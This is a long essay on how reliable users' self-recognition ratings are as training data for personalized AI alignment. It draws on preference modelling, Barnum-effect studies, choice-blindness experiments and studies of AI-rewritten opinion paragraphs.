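# How reliable is self-recognition as a training signal for personalized alignment

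## What a person judges when they say "that's what I'd say"

Personalized alignment adapts an AI model's behavior to one individual, either by training the model further or by giving it information about that person. Companies that build language models more commonly collect judgments from many people and train a single model on the pooled result. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that the pooled result fits an average user who may match no real person. The most direct way to get the information needed to adapt a model to one person is to show them an answer and ask whether it is what they would say or want. Their verdict is a self-recognition judgment. How useful it is for training depends on how closely it matches the person's disposition, meaning what they would in fact say, choose or feel in a given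 kind of situation.

Gmail users already make roughly this kind of judgment. Google's model Gemini drafts a reply in the tone and style of the user's past emails. The user then taps the draft, edits it if necessary, and sends it, according to Google's help page. Suppose a supplier asks a manager for another week to make a delivery, and the draft grants the request in two warm paragraphs. She thinks "that's what I'd say", gives the draft the top rating, and sends it. But her sent folder has eleven earlier replies to similar requests, nearly all of them one line long.

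### One click, three questions

Her rating could answer any of three questions. The answer to "Would I say this?" is a prediction of her own behavior, and her sent folder suggests that the prediction is wrong. The answer to "Do I want this?" is a preference, and she may well prefer the warm version to anything she would have typed. The answer to "Do I approve of this?" is an endorsement, a judgment she would stand by after some thought. She could like the draft, send it, and still believe that she gives in to suppliers too easily.

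In practice, people's answers to one of these questions can differ from their answers to another. In a trial of an email-writing tool, *PersonaMail* (2026), users rated its first drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, against 4.31 for drafts from Gemini with Gmail. Some of them explained that the tool made them "aware of aspects they would struggle to consider on their own". Including such aspects makes a draft a better email but a worse prediction of what the user would have written, so a high rating isn't evidence that the draft resembles the user's own writing. The developers of another email assistant, *Panza* (2024), tested in separate studies whether users found the drafts useful and whether the drafts captured their authors' style. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish a "personalized" agent, which is a tool customized for someone, from a "personal"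 agent, which replicates them.

Endorsement differs from preference partly because people choose things they would not defend. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives some reasons this happens, including that a person may not know what a choice will lead to, may be addicted, or may discount the future too steeply. People also scale down their wants to fit poor circumstances and choose accordingly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through choices and clicks are not enough for robust alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as proxies for a person's values, which makes them useful but unfit to be the target themselves.

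What counts as a wrong judgment depends on which question the person was answering. A prediction can be checked against behavior. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this for 1,052 American adults. The study had a language model imitate each participant and compared its answers with the ones that person had given on a long-running social survey. The model matched 59.7% of answers when given a short paragraph participants had written about themselves, 60.4% when given only demographic facts, and 69.4% when given a transcript of a two-hour interview. Guessing the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3%. The paragraphs may still have been accurate, since a description of one's background and personality can be true and leave out nearly everything the survey covers. But a description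 its author would readily endorse was no more useful for predicting their answers than age, gender and similar facts.

Friends and colleagues offer a second check on "would say", because they have seen how the person writes. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) had human judges rank candidate replies to pick out the one a particular person wrote. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, imitations in that work did fairly well with strangers but failed with the person's acquaintances. In their own game, an interrogator chats with the real person and an impersonator at once and tries to tell them apart. Twenty friends and colleagues of one researcher played against a language model that drew on ten years of the researcher's messages, and 13 identified the real person. With so few rounds, guessing could have produced that result. Outside judges have blind spots too, since a colleague knows how the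 manager writes to colleagues but may never have seen how she writes to suppliers.

The natural test of a preference is whether the person makes the same choice again, perhaps even when it means giving something up. Testing endorsement requires asking the person to look back. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as the degree to which a person still supports a whole course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end. For the manager, that means asking her in a month, when she knows whether the delivery arrived, if she is glad the reply went out. Her answer will reflect the outcome as well as the email itself, so later satisfaction is a noisy check.

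### From a judgment to a training record

Little of this survives in the data that developers train on, which usually consists of preference labels, records that a person preferred one answer to another. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, collected judgments from 1,500 people in 75 countries and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants wrote a prompt, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which produced a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) later trained models on this material, using records that contained the prompt, the preferred answer, the other answer, and information about the user. These records show which answer the person preferred but not by how much, so a pair rated 90 and 30 yields the same kind of record as a pair rated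 61 and 60.

Besides ratings and choices, a system can learn a user's preferences from their edits. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes a benchmark called PRELUDE, in which a user rewrites any draft they find unsatisfactory. The system infers the user's preferences from the changes and receives a larger penalty for more extensive ones. Users can also describe their preferences directly. PRISM participants wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. For one of their comparison models, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o condense each person's statements, demographics and past ratings into a short profile for the model's prompt. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message instead of ratings. If the user complains that an answer was too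 long, the method compares the probability of each word in that answer before and after the model is given the complaint, then trains the model to lower the probability of words that the complaint made less likely.

Methods that rely on corrections treat an accepted answer as having no problems. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an answer that draws no criticism triggers no corrective update. The feedback in that study came from other models and simulated students. With a real user, any mismatch the user missed would go uncorrected.

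To get from labels to something a computer can maximize, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

P is the probability that the person picks answer A over answer B. The utilities u_A and u_B are numbers that measure how strongly the person favors each answer. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) with e ≈ 2.718, turns any difference z between them into a number between 0 and 1. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for answer A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding 10 to both utilities changes nothing, because only the difference matters.

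Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the recorded choices and looking for the utilities that make them most probable. If the manager picks the warm draft over the curt one in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in utility is the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.1. A reward model learns from preference labels to produce such scores for answers nobody has rated yet. Kirk and colleagues trained their model without a separate reward model. Their training objective replaces u with a measure of how much more probable an answer is under the new model than under the old one.

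The formula has no term for the question the person was answering. Labels from "would I say this?" and from "do I want this?" yield utilities that appear to be on the same scale, though they measure different things. The formula also doesn't separate kinds of inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grant that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts can reasonably count as having a weak preference for A. They worry about people who have no view and answer because someone asked, or whose choices follow the order in which the answers appear on the screen. The formula gives a utility difference of zero both for someone who answers at random and for someone who has weighed two drafts and finds them equally good.

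Kirk and colleagues tested their models by asking PRISM participants to choose the answer they most preferred and then, separately, the one that felt most personalized to them. Training data seldom record this distinction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the related criticism that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on human judgments, treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste the same way.

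### Consistent is not the same as correct

In psychological testing, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it tracks what it is supposed to measure. Self-recognition ratings are valid if they track how the person tends to write. If a manager gives a warm draft top marks every time she sees it, but keeps writing one-line replies when she writes them herself, her ratings are highly reliable but not valid.

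Ghafouri and colleagues give an example from ordinary annotation, in which one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer with perfect consistency for months, so repeating the questions will never expose the difference. Their criteria for a genuine preference include that it is stable over time and across wordings, and that it predicts what the person actually chooses. Only that last test would catch the manager. Low reliability does limit validity, since ratings that change at random cannot track anything closely, but high reliability does not establish it.

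### What an acceptance is worth

*Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle* (Munis, 2026) reports company data in which 70% of the enterprise users of Gemini's "Help Me Write" tool took its suggestion. We can't tell from this figure whether users recognized themselves in the suggestions, because it isn't compared with how many would have taken a suggestion in a colleague's style.

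The missing quantity is the false acceptance rate, which is how often people accept an answer as their own when it does not match their disposition. Suppose the manager accepts 90% of the drafts that match what she would write and 60% of plausible imitations. If she sees 50 of each, she accepts 45 matches and 30 imitations, so 45 of her 75 acceptances, or 60%, are correct. Each draft had a 50% chance of being a match before she judged it, so her "yes" raises that chance by ten percentage points.

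An acceptance multiplies the odds of a match by the ratio of her two acceptance rates, here 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If she accepted only 10% of imitations, an acceptance would raise the chance of a match to 90%. If she accepted imitations as often as matches, the chance would stay at 50%, however sure she felt. In this example, her rejections are more informative than her acceptances. She rejects 5 matches and 20 imitations, so a rejected draft is an imitation 80% of the time.

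More clicks help if her mistakes are independent. Ten acceptances of drafts from the same system would then multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, to about 58 to 1. But if she accepts anything polite and grammatical, the tenth acceptance adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The classic demonstration of the problem is Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test and a week later handed each a typed sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from a newsstand astrology book. Thirty-four students rated the sketch 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well it revealed their character, and on average they marked 10.2 of its 13 statements as true. Forer concluded that a client's confirmation of a description is useless when the description fits nearly everyone.

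*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the research that followed and points out that people accept such statements because the statements do fit and there is nothing to compare them with. Accepting them therefore doesn't prove that people do not know themselves. In one experiment it describes, participants who had to say whether a sketch described them "as a unique person" called it accurate but not unique. In other studies, people thought their sketch was truer of themselves than of people in general, so the ability to notice that a sketch is generic seems to depend on how directly the researcher asks. An email that reads "Thanks, Tuesday works for me" has the same weakness as Forer's sketch. Nearly everyone would be right to accept it as something they would say, so a developer learns almost nothing about any one of them from their answer.

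The same caution applies to ratings of "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person. In *CogniPair* (2025), 20 people watched their twins on simulated speed dates, rated the twins' behavior 5.6 out of 7 for fidelity, and agreed with 74% of their choices. To judge whether this shows likeness, we would want to know how often the same people agree with a stranger's twin. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins' answers with the real answers of the people they imitated, and found the twins only minimally better than personas with no individual information. This gives us reason to doubt that the 74% agreement shows likeness, but the two projects used different systems and tasks, so the gap between their results does not measure how generously people rate their own twins.

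### Evidence or authority

So far we have treated the manager's rating as evidence about her, which can be right or wrong. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that human feedback can also play a quite different role. On the evidence model, people's judgments matter because of their content and whether it reflects some independent standard. On the authority model, they matter because of who makes them. The person decides what the system should do and doesn't claim to have discovered anything. (In the third model, extension, annotators stand in for a company's designers and try to answer as the designers would.) Coyne notes that if people are simply asked which output they prefer, we need not treat their answers as evidence of anything.

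Coyne is writing about groups of annotators, who gain authority by being a representative sample of the public, so applying this to one user and her own assistant takes a further step. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has authority merely for being an annotator, and would mostly leave matters of style to the company that built the model. The manager's claim to authority most plausibly rests on the fact that the email goes out under her name and she will answer for it. That seems a good reason to let her decide about her own correspondence, but a weak one for letting her decide things that mainly affect other people.

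On the authority reading, she cannot simply be mistaken about what she endorses. If she declares that her replies to suppliers should be warm from now on, the eleven curt emails in her sent folder are not evidence that she is wrong, since she may want an assistant that writes better than she does. She can still decide badly. She may have skimmed the draft and missed that it grants the extension, or she may change her mind next month. Both are reasons to let her revise the decision, but neither is a measurement error, so the usual checks on annotators no longer serve their purpose. Coyne observes that comparing people's answers with an answer key, or with one another's, makes sense when there is a standard to converge on, but not when people are exercising authority.

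"I would have written this," however, is a claim about behavior, and the manager's emails can show it to be false. Coyne accepts that one judgment may serve as both evidence and authority, but warns about instructions that leave people unsure which is wanted. Annotators whose job is to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own convictions, and the resulting data mix all three. A rating button with no question attached leaves the manager just as unsure, and whoever trains a model on her click has to guess what she meant.

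## Whether people notice when an answer is not theirs

Learning from a person's acceptances works only if that person objects when an answer is wrong. In an extreme test of this, psychologists let someone choose between two options, then hand over the rejected one and see whether the person objects. They call failure to notice the swap "choice blindness."

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method with photographs of women's faces. An experimenter held up two photographs, and participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some rounds, participants then picked it up and explained their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, each photograph hid a second card showing the other face. The experimenter slid the hidden card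 across the table and covered the original with a sleeve. After about two seconds with no picture in view, participants picked up the face they had rejected and explained why they had preferred it.

Two of the 120 participants saw at once how the card trick worked and were excluded. The other 118 noticed 46 of 354 swaps on the spot, or 13%. Johansson and colleagues counted any sign of noticing, including a remark that something had gone wrong with the choice. Afterwards they interviewed everyone with increasingly pointed questions, and anyone who claimed to have noticed a switch could pick out the suspicious pictures. They gave credit even to people who also picked pictures that had not been swapped. By this generous count, participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps.

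Among participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would spot such a swap if someone tried it on them. In an earlier computer version with 18 people, participants missed nearly two thirds of the swaps, even though an eye tracker confirmed that they looked at the faces both before and after choosing.

### Swapped opinions

Few people have a settled view on which of two strangers is better looking, so perhaps participants had little to compare the swapped face with. Moral opinions should be easier to defend. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

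Participants filled in a survey on a clipboard, with some of the first page's statements printed on a lightly glued slip. When they folded that page behind the board, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read three answers aloud, two of them reversed, then restated each position and asked for their reasons.

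Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed controversies, but 69% missed at least one of their two reversals. Over half argued at least once for the opposite of their earlier rating, clearly enough that three judges who did not know the rating all agreed on which side they had taken. Those who noticed a reversal assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

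Hall and colleagues resist concluding that anyone who missed a reversal had no real opinion, because that would imply that about half of all Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

A second survey, during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, produced fewer corrections. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 participants, an experimenter watched them answer, secretly filled in a second sheet that favored the other side, and stuck it over the original. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person. When asked to explain some of the altered answers, participants corrected 22% of those they discussed, and 47% of participants corrected none.

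The experimenter then added up the answers to see which coalition each person favored, and 92% accepted a total that contradicted the voting intention they had stated at the start. This figure adds less evidence than it seems to, because people watched the addition and, as Hall and colleagues point out, someone who has not objected to the individual answers has no obvious reason to reject their sum.

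### Swapped words

In the surveys, participants were looking at a record of what they had done a few minutes earlier. In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (2014), Lind, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice a change to a word while they were still saying it. They analyzed data from 78 Swedish speakers who heard themselves through sound-isolating headphones during a Stroop test, in which people see the name of a color, often printed in a different color, and say the color of the print. Four times during the test, when a speaker said "grå" (gray), the system blocked the word and played a recording of the same speaker saying "grön" (green), or the other way round. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

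When the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the speaker's own word, participants detected 32% of the exchanges, and few of them had more than a vague suspicion. Across all timings, participants took the inserted word for their own in 85% of the undetected exchanges. Some even corrected the word as if they had misspoken ("I mean gray").

The detection rate is disputed. Lind and colleagues discarded all 129 trials that came after a participant's first detection. Meekings and colleagues recalculated the rate without these exclusions and got 73%. In reply, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, argued that people who had caught one exchange were listening for the next, whereas the experiment was about everyday listening. Counting only each person's first exchange gives 38%, although half of those exchanges were badly timed and so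 easier to catch. The review *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* cites the 73% figure and adds that the effort of the Stroop test may have left people less able to catch errors.

Both figures are useful because the 38% describes speakers who had no reason to suspect anything, while the 73% includes many who had learned that the system could get their words wrong. Someone who has used an AI assistant for a month and seen it make mistakes is probably more like the second group.

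### Swapped AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the procedure on the kind of judgment developers collect. Fifty crowdworkers each read 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset for training reward models and picked the better answer in each pair. In half of the rounds, they then saw a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice in writing. Four times per worker, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

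One worker was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which states that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Such clear adoption of the swapped answer was not typical. Wu compared each justification with both answers and sorted the 200 cases as follows:

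| What the worker wrote | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to fit either ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. Wu reads it as implicit memory: the original choice still shaped what people wrote, although they did not identify the swap. But a worker who already had a reason in mind could have typed it without rereading the answer on the page, and so missed the swap. Others may have noticed and said nothing. Wu found some form of awareness in 40% of the participants, including nine who had not objected to any swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

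The 9% is therefore better read as a minimum. A worker counted as noticing only if they wrote explicitly that the answer was not the one they had selected, so merely criticizing the answer on the page did not qualify. Language models classified the justifications, and their classifications matched perfectly on which workers had objected, which is easy to see in a text. Deciding which answer a justification draws on takes more judgment. Wu checked those classifications manually and still recommends that independent people check a sample.

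### Noticing and keeping quiet

In all of these experiments, the evidence for what people noticed is mainly what they said. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, set out to separate noticing from reporting. Their 41 participants picked the more beautiful of two color photographs 30 times. In eight rounds, a computer displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds, and participants then had to explain their choice. Meanwhile, an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise.

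Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters explained the trick and gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs, participants correctly identified 84% of the swaps and wrongly named fewer than one pair each on average. The gap between what people mentioned and what they later identified was widest for the first swap, which 10 people mentioned at the time and 31 identified later. Participants' pupils also widened more on swapped rounds than on ordinary ones, even when they said nothing.

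Of the 13 participants who mentioned some swaps but not others, 11 said they stayed silent because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the 10 who never mentioned any, 9 stayed silent because they took the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. One of these 10 was visibly surprised by the first two swaps ("Huh? I did not choose that") but still gave reasons for the choice.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. People who remember both the photograph they chose and the one they had to explain can work out later that the two differed, even if they did not notice at the time. All 41 participants said they had noticed the swaps, but only after learning that there had been some. Stronger evidence comes from the 30 who brought up the changed pictures when asked only whether anything about the experiment was special. The pupil data also suggest that something registered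 at the time, although pupils can react to a surprise that the person never consciously notices. Only 16 recordings were usable for swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, too few to show whether their pupils reacted.

Grassi and colleagues show that participants in such experiments can notice many swaps without saying so. This does not establish that participants in the original card experiment did the same. Grassi and colleagues gave people more time and more swaps, and it is easier to believe in a computer error than in a photograph that changes as it is passed across a table. In the card experiment, asking whether anything seemed odd would have added only one detection, and many participants were astonished when they learned of the trick.

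Two other studies had similar results. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents detected about 10% of swaps immediately but more than half in retrospect. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the political experiment in Argentina and found that people were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not detect the change.

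Whether people report a swap also depends on who they think is at fault. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, ran the face experiment on a computer with 77 students. Participants explained each choice by clicking one of seven buttons, such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". Although one button read "I chose the other card", they reported only about one swap in five.

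Between the eighth and ninth rounds, some of the students saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing a researcher fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills for this kind of problem. On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher pressed the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a control group that saw no error. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

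Marchant and colleagues got a similar result when an actor in the waiting room spoke badly of the laboratory, and a weaker one when 442 people online read a welcome message that made the researchers sound inexperienced. Both effects appeared only on the first swap. They propose that a swap creates a faint sense of error, which people report only if it passes a threshold, and that the threshold is lower when the experimenters seem likely to have made a mistake. People with a low opinion of the researchers also pressed the button slightly more often when the card was the right one, so part of the effect was a greater readiness to complain.

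If the same holds for AI assistants, an assistant's good reputation could make users' feedback less reliable. A manager who believes her assistant knows her style well may blame an odd draft on her own mood or memory, and send it.

### When people notice more

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, observe that researchers have replicated choice blindness across a variety of domains. But in the experiments described here, the share of swaps that adults reported immediately ranged from 9% to 56%, so no single figure could serve as a general rate of false acceptance. Much of the research has examined what affects this rate.

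In the moral survey, the stronger a participant's opinion (the further the rating was from the middle of the scale), the more likely they were to notice the reversal. Participants still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Extreme ratings also changed the most when the statement was reversed (a 9 became in effect a 1, while a 6 became a 4), so it isn't clear whether participants were reacting to the strength of their opinion or to the size of the change. The political survey offers some evidence that size was not the reason, since the answers people corrected had not moved any further than the ones they didn't correct.

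People were more likely to notice a swap when they were confident in that particular choice. In the photograph experiment, each additional point of confidence on a nine-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting a swap by about 1.5. But people who described their moral opinions as strong in general caught no more reversals than anyone else, and in the political survey neither self-rated engagement nor certainty about one's views made a difference.

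Evidence is mixed on whether people notice a swap more often when the two options look less alike. Johansson and colleagues found no difference in detection between a set of similar faces and a set of dissimilar ones. Marchant and colleagues chose the least similar pairs from a larger pool, and detection stayed low. Grassi and colleagues conclude from their two experiments together that the difference between the options matters a great deal. But in their experiment with color photographs, people reported swaps about equally often whether the two pictures had similar or different beauty scores.

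Giving people a stake in the choice has not reliably improved detection either. A chance to win a 50-euro coupon did not significantly change how often people reported swapped photographs, and adolescents did no better when the choice was more relevant to them. But in the same series of studies, children choosing between toys immediately noticed at least half of the swaps. Detection can also depend on the material in ways that are hard to predict. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of swaps between sad ones.

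In the card experiment, people detected swaps more often when they had more time to choose. Experience of being tricked also raises detection. In the photograph experiment, the odds of reporting a swap nearly doubled with each successive swap. Telling people that errors may occur could be less effective than letting them catch one. Marchant and colleagues cite an eyewitness study in which a warning before the swap did not raise the detection rate, though it may have made people quicker to respond.

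### From a missed swap to a wrong label

In ordinary annotation, the platform stores the annotator's original click, made with both answers on the screen. A worker who later misses a swap on the justification page has still given the label they meant to give, so the 91% of swaps that passed without objection is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong. Wu argues that missing a swap and noticing it but staying silent have the same effect on training, because the platform records the same corrupted label either way. This holds only if the platform changes the label after the annotator's choice, or asks the annotator to confirm it and records the reply. Wu's separate experiments, which train reward models on deliberately flipped labels, measure how much damage wrong labels would do, not how common they are.

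The task also differs from self-recognition. Wu's workers read "You selected this response as the better one", and had to contradict that statement unprompted if they wanted to object. A person asked "Is this what you would say?" knows that "no" is an acceptable answer. Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps at once if asked to look for them. They did not test this, but the high detection rate among speakers who had already caught one exchange supports it.

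Many of the swaps were also between close alternatives. The two AI answers in a pair could be nearly identical, since Wu required them to differ by only a little over 10% on a standard measure of how many characters one would have to edit. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so many of their choices were probably near ties. Some people in the photograph experiment also described their choices this way, and one called a choice "a 50:50 decision". A person who accepts the runner-up in a near tie gets an answer that suits them almost as well. The moral survey is a harder test because a reversed statement is not a close alternative to the original.

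People asked directly about answers that clearly differ from their own would therefore probably notice more of the mismatches than participants in choice-blindness experiments did. But those participants had an advantage over the user of an AI assistant, because they could compare the swapped item with their memory of a real choice made moments earlier. A manager reading a draft has not yet written her own reply, so she has to compare the draft with what she imagines she would have written. Experiments with swaps cannot measure how well she does that.

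These findings apply more directly to systems that present a guess about the user as something the user has already said. For example, the manager's assistant might compile a profile from her past ratings, including the line "You prefer warm, detailed replies to suppliers", and keep each line unless she deletes it. Like the people with the clipboard, she would be reading a statement of her own views that she may never have expressed, and nobody would have asked her whether it is right.

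The control group in the experiment with the Windows error gives a rough idea of how much a developer could infer from the manager's silence. Those students pressed "I chose the other card" on 18% of the swaps and on about 3% of the rounds without a swap. If the manager objects at the same rates and half of the lines in her profile are wrong, the chance that a line is wrong rises from 50% to 85% when she deletes it, but falls only to 46% when she leaves it alone. A developer who counts her silence as agreement therefore has almost no evidence that she agrees.

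## Whether people recognize their own opinions and style in AI text

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people to write down a political opinion, edit an AI version until it reflected that opinion, and choose between the two. Most preferred the AI version, even though it gave readers a different impression of them.

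### Opinions in an AI's words

The main study had 1,501 writers, who matched the UK adult population in age, gender and race. The researchers gave each writer three political proposals, such as mandatory COVID-19 vaccination, picked at random from a pool of 100. Writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph using only the rating, only the reasons, or only the writer's paragraph.

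Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they preferred the AI paragraph in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63%), preferred their own in 708 (16%), and had no preference in the rest. Convenience is an unlikely explanation, because they had already written their own paragraphs. In 1,477 of the 2,835 cases (52%), or about a third of all cases, writers said they preferred the AI text because it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

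A model that received only the rating had to make up the reasons for it. Writers still edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs it wrote and preferred more than half of them to their own.

Röttger and colleagues then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people, without mentioning AI, and asked for their impressions of each text and its writer. The main comparison includes the writers' edits and leaves out cases where writers preferred their own version. The researchers also asked the writers to rate how acceptable they would find various changes of this kind, with 50 as neutral.

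| Readers' impression | Change with AI (points out of 100) | Acceptability to writers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

With AI, writers also came across as more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and slightly less angry (−3.7). Readers thought them better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. The writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident changed the most. AI added 18.3 points at the tenth percentile of confidence and 2.6 points at the ninetieth, so writers sounded more alike than in their own words.

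The changes were smaller when the model started from the writer's own paragraph. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating, 6.0 when the researchers told it to "improve" the writer's paragraph, and 4.8 when they told it to "rewrite" the paragraph.

AI can also make opinions look more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that extensive use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. They also found that models changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. Röttger's study set people a different task, and its models always had some information about the writer's position. Whether AI makes opinions look more extreme or more neutral may therefore depend on how much of their view people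 give the model.

### Warnings, instructions and reward models

Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet endorsed paragraphs that made them seem that way. Röttger and colleagues considered that writers might not know AI does this, or might accept it in exchange for clearer writing.

Röttger and colleagues tested the first explanation on another 669 writers. Some had to click through a warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. Depending on the group, the warning said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. They conclude that ignorance of these effects is an unlikely explanation.

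This rules out less than it might seem, because the warning described a general tendency. A writer could believe it and still see nothing extreme in the paragraph on the screen. Showing writers how readers had rated that paragraph would have been a better test of whether they noticed the change.

Another experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tried to make the AI text itself more faithful by adding 113 words to the model's instructions, asking it to preserve the writer's position. The addition had no statistically significant effect. AI made opinions seem 6.2 points more extreme with it and 7.4 points more extreme without it.

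Reranking worked better. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem to readers. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The AI produced ten candidate paragraphs, and the system picked the one with the smallest gap between the two predictions, weighting gaps toward the extreme about 1.5 times as heavily as gaps toward the middle. This cut the shift toward extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

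However, writers liked the reranked paragraphs less, preferring the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the gains in clarity and confidence. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others.

Two further experiments suggest that preferring the AI text can be sensible. In a game with real money, 802 readers entrusted an average of 1.56 pence more of a 20-pence stake to the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. Among 7,996 other readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive, by 1.41 points out of 100. Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions more. A writer who wants to persuade people therefore has a good reason to pick the AI version, even if they would never have put it that way.

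### Editing a draft until it sounds right

It is hard to say exactly how extreme someone's opinion is, but their style can be compared with samples of their writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can edit AI drafts into their own style. The 81 participants each chose six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. They wrote two alone. For the other four, they supplied some details, received an AI draft, and edited it for at least two minutes. They then rated how well each text captured their style.

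To measure style, Baumler and colleagues used a model called LUAR, which learned from texts by known authors. It turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and vectors of texts by the same author tend to point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction. Baumler and colleagues chose LUAR because it did best at matching the participants' unaided texts to their authors.

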